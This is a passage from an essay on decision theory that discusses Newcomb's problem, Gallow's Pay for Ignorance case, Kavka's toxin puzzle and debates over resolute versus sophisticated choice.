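Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it could expect if it learned that it had performed the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An evidentialist should therefore take only the opaque box, and the same holds for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

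Evidentialists and causalists agree that evidentialists tend to leave with more money. Meacham quotes the challenge to causalists: "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Causalists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, so a rational person can expect to be poorer in such a game. Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying, although he accepts that it gives causalists a consistent position.

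A third verdict is that the agent should have committed herself earlier. A causalist who hears about the game before the predictor does her work should pay to have someone lock the clear box, because the predictor would then put the million in the other one. The last row of the table shows that the lock only harms her after the prediction has been made, just as Row gained nothing by giving up Down after Column had chosen. This verdict explains why a causalist would want fewer options, but it doesn't help one who first hears about the game when the boxes are already on the table. Meacham points out that if we excuse Eve's losses because she can't bind herself, a causalist can answer the argument about wealth in the same way, by saying that she is poor only because she had no chance to bind herself in time.

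### Should the agent regret the extra box?

Yudkowsky claims in *Harmful Options* that an ideal rational agent wouldn't want to lose the option of taking both boxes. If it has to take only the opaque box, and someone then offers it the choice of taking both, it shouldn't regret the offer. Regret would mean that the agent was fighting its "own ritual of cognition", which picks the worse option whenever it is available.

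This is plainly right for an agent that would leave the clear box alone anyway, because the predictor expects that and the million is still there. For a causalist, it depends on whether the predictor foresaw the offer. If the offer surprises the predictor after she has filled the boxes, the causalist takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. If the predictor foresaw it, the offer costs the causalist $999,000.

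Yudkowsky would take the causalist's regret as a sign that something is wrong with how causalists choose. The causalist can answer that she regrets the predictor's reaction, much as the night cashier regrets being able to open the safe, and that leaving $1,000 behind wouldn't get her the million. We can't decide between them without first deciding whether taking one box or two is rational, so the claim about regret doesn't give evidentialists a new argument.

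The claim also fails for some predictors, whichever theory is right. Suppose a predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who is free to take both boxes, no matter what they would do with that freedom. Every sensible agent will then take both and get $1,000, but would have received $1 million without the option to take both. A better way of choosing can't prevent this loss, because the predictor responds only to whether the agent has the option.

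Yudkowsky also restricts the claim to extremely idealised agents, because real ones use computing power on every option they consider. He remarks that you could write an unbeatable chess program in a single line if the winning move were the only legal one.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Evidentialists can do badly too. In Gallow's case Pay for Ignorance, the imaginary agent Sia is an evidentialist who wants only paperclips. She first chooses whether to hand over 90 paperclips, and then whether to hand over a single paperclip. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong studied her program and gave her 100 paperclips if it showed that she would hand over the single one. She learns the prediction before the second choice if she keeps the 90, but not if she hands them over.

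| | Hands over the 1 | Keeps the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 90 and stays ignorant | 9 | −90 |
| Pays nothing and hears the prediction | 99 | 0 |

If Sia doesn't know the prediction, her second choice is Newcomb's problem. Handing over the paperclip would be good evidence that she already has the 100, so she hands it over. If she does know the prediction, handing over the paperclip would give her no new evidence and would only lose her a paperclip, so she would keep it. The predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing.

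A sophisticated Sia, who plans around her own later choices, knows her best plan is to give up nothing now and hand over the single paperclip afterwards, which would leave her with 99. But she can't rely on her later self to hand it over. She expects to end up with nothing if she hears the prediction, so she gives up 90 to avoid hearing it and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia, who sticks to the best plan, ends up with 99, as does a Sia who can bind herself to it.

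Removing options from the sophisticated Sia shows which one harms her. Without the option of paying for ignorance, she would end up with nothing, so that option is worth 9 to her. Without the option of keeping the last paperclip, she would pay nothing at the first stage and get 99. Having that second option therefore lowers her payoff by 90, although she never uses it.

Good's theorem doesn't apply to her case, since what the predictor gave her depends on how she would act if she knew the prediction. A causalist would have no reason to give anything up to avoid learning the prediction, but she would do even worse, because she would keep the single paperclip whether or not she knew it, and so get nothing.

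Suppose a Sia keeps the 90, hears the prediction and then keeps the last paperclip as well, so she ends up with nothing. Gallow notes that she makes one mistake under both theories, but at different stages. She went wrong at the first stage on the sophisticated view, by relying on a plan she wasn't going to follow. Her plan was fine on the resolute view, and she went wrong at the second stage by abandoning it.

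### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an agent that would be much richer if it couldn't change its mind. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner finds at midnight tonight that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, because it will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

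Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. You will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. You know this tonight, so you can't expect to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight doesn't work either, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

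In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you miss out on a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin because you will be free not to drink it. If you could hire someone to kill you unless you drank it, or sign a contract giving everything you own to a political party you hate if you didn't, you could easily form the intention and would be a million dollars richer after a day of illness. The billionaire offering the money forbids such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

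Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe even if someone offers to pay us for believing something else. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide agreement that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention just by deciding to, with the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters.

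An evidentialist has no advantage here. She can check her bank balance by the afternoon, so drinking would give her no new information about the money, just as the last paperclip gave Sia no new information once she had heard the prediction.

### Resolute choice

Gauthier and McClennen blame the theory of choice in these cases, not the extra options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns overall, even if this sometimes means choosing an act that doesn't best serve them. People who stick to plans that were worth making get the billionaire's money, unlike people who judge each act separately when its time comes. So if you did well to plan to drink the toxin, Gauthier and McClennen say you are rationally required to drink it.

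On this view, the sophisticated Sia wastes 90 paperclips because she wrongly believes it would be irrational to hand over one. An Eve who planned to take a million pieces would take a million and stop, though she would still have no best plan to choose. Andreou suggests in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if rational agents can be resolute, giving something up to remove or penalise one's own later options may be needlessly roundabout, and only irrationally irresolute agents would need to do it.

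The obvious objection is that when the afternoon comes, drinking the toxin will make you ill and do you no good. The money may have been an excellent reason to form the plan, but you already have it. Gauthier's defence needs the rationality of the intention to carry over to the act, and Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that Quinn's man should stop before the pain gets bad, but there is no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin. Many who find drinking it absurd count that against resolute choice.

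The philosopher Michael Bratman takes a more modest view that treats the two cases differently. He holds that rational planners should generally not abandon a plan if they will later regret doing so. Quinn's man would eventually regret going up one setting at a time, so he has a reason to stick to a plan of stopping early. Someone who had a million dollars and poured the toxin down the sink would have nothing to regret. She would therefore have no such reason to drink it, and Bratman's view doesn't help her get the million in the first place.

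Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that stopping in time requires a plan. Someone who is surfing the web instead of writing a memo can always continue for one more second and still finish the memo, but can't continue indefinitely. They think it is enough to stop at some acceptable point, even though stopping isn't the best thing to do at that moment. By the same reasoning, the agent that was preparing for its task would be permitted to attempt it on day 1,000 without a deadline or an earlier resolution.

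Both sides can agree that you would be better off tonight if you were someone who was going to drink the toxin. They disagree about whether such a person is more rational or merely luckier in this situation. If the person is merely luckier, a perfectly rational agent has reason to welcome a restriction that forces it to drink. Otherwise, the agent doesn't need the restriction, but it has to be resolute already. Kavka allows that promising yourself to drink would work if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises. You can't become that sort of person by midnight just for the money.
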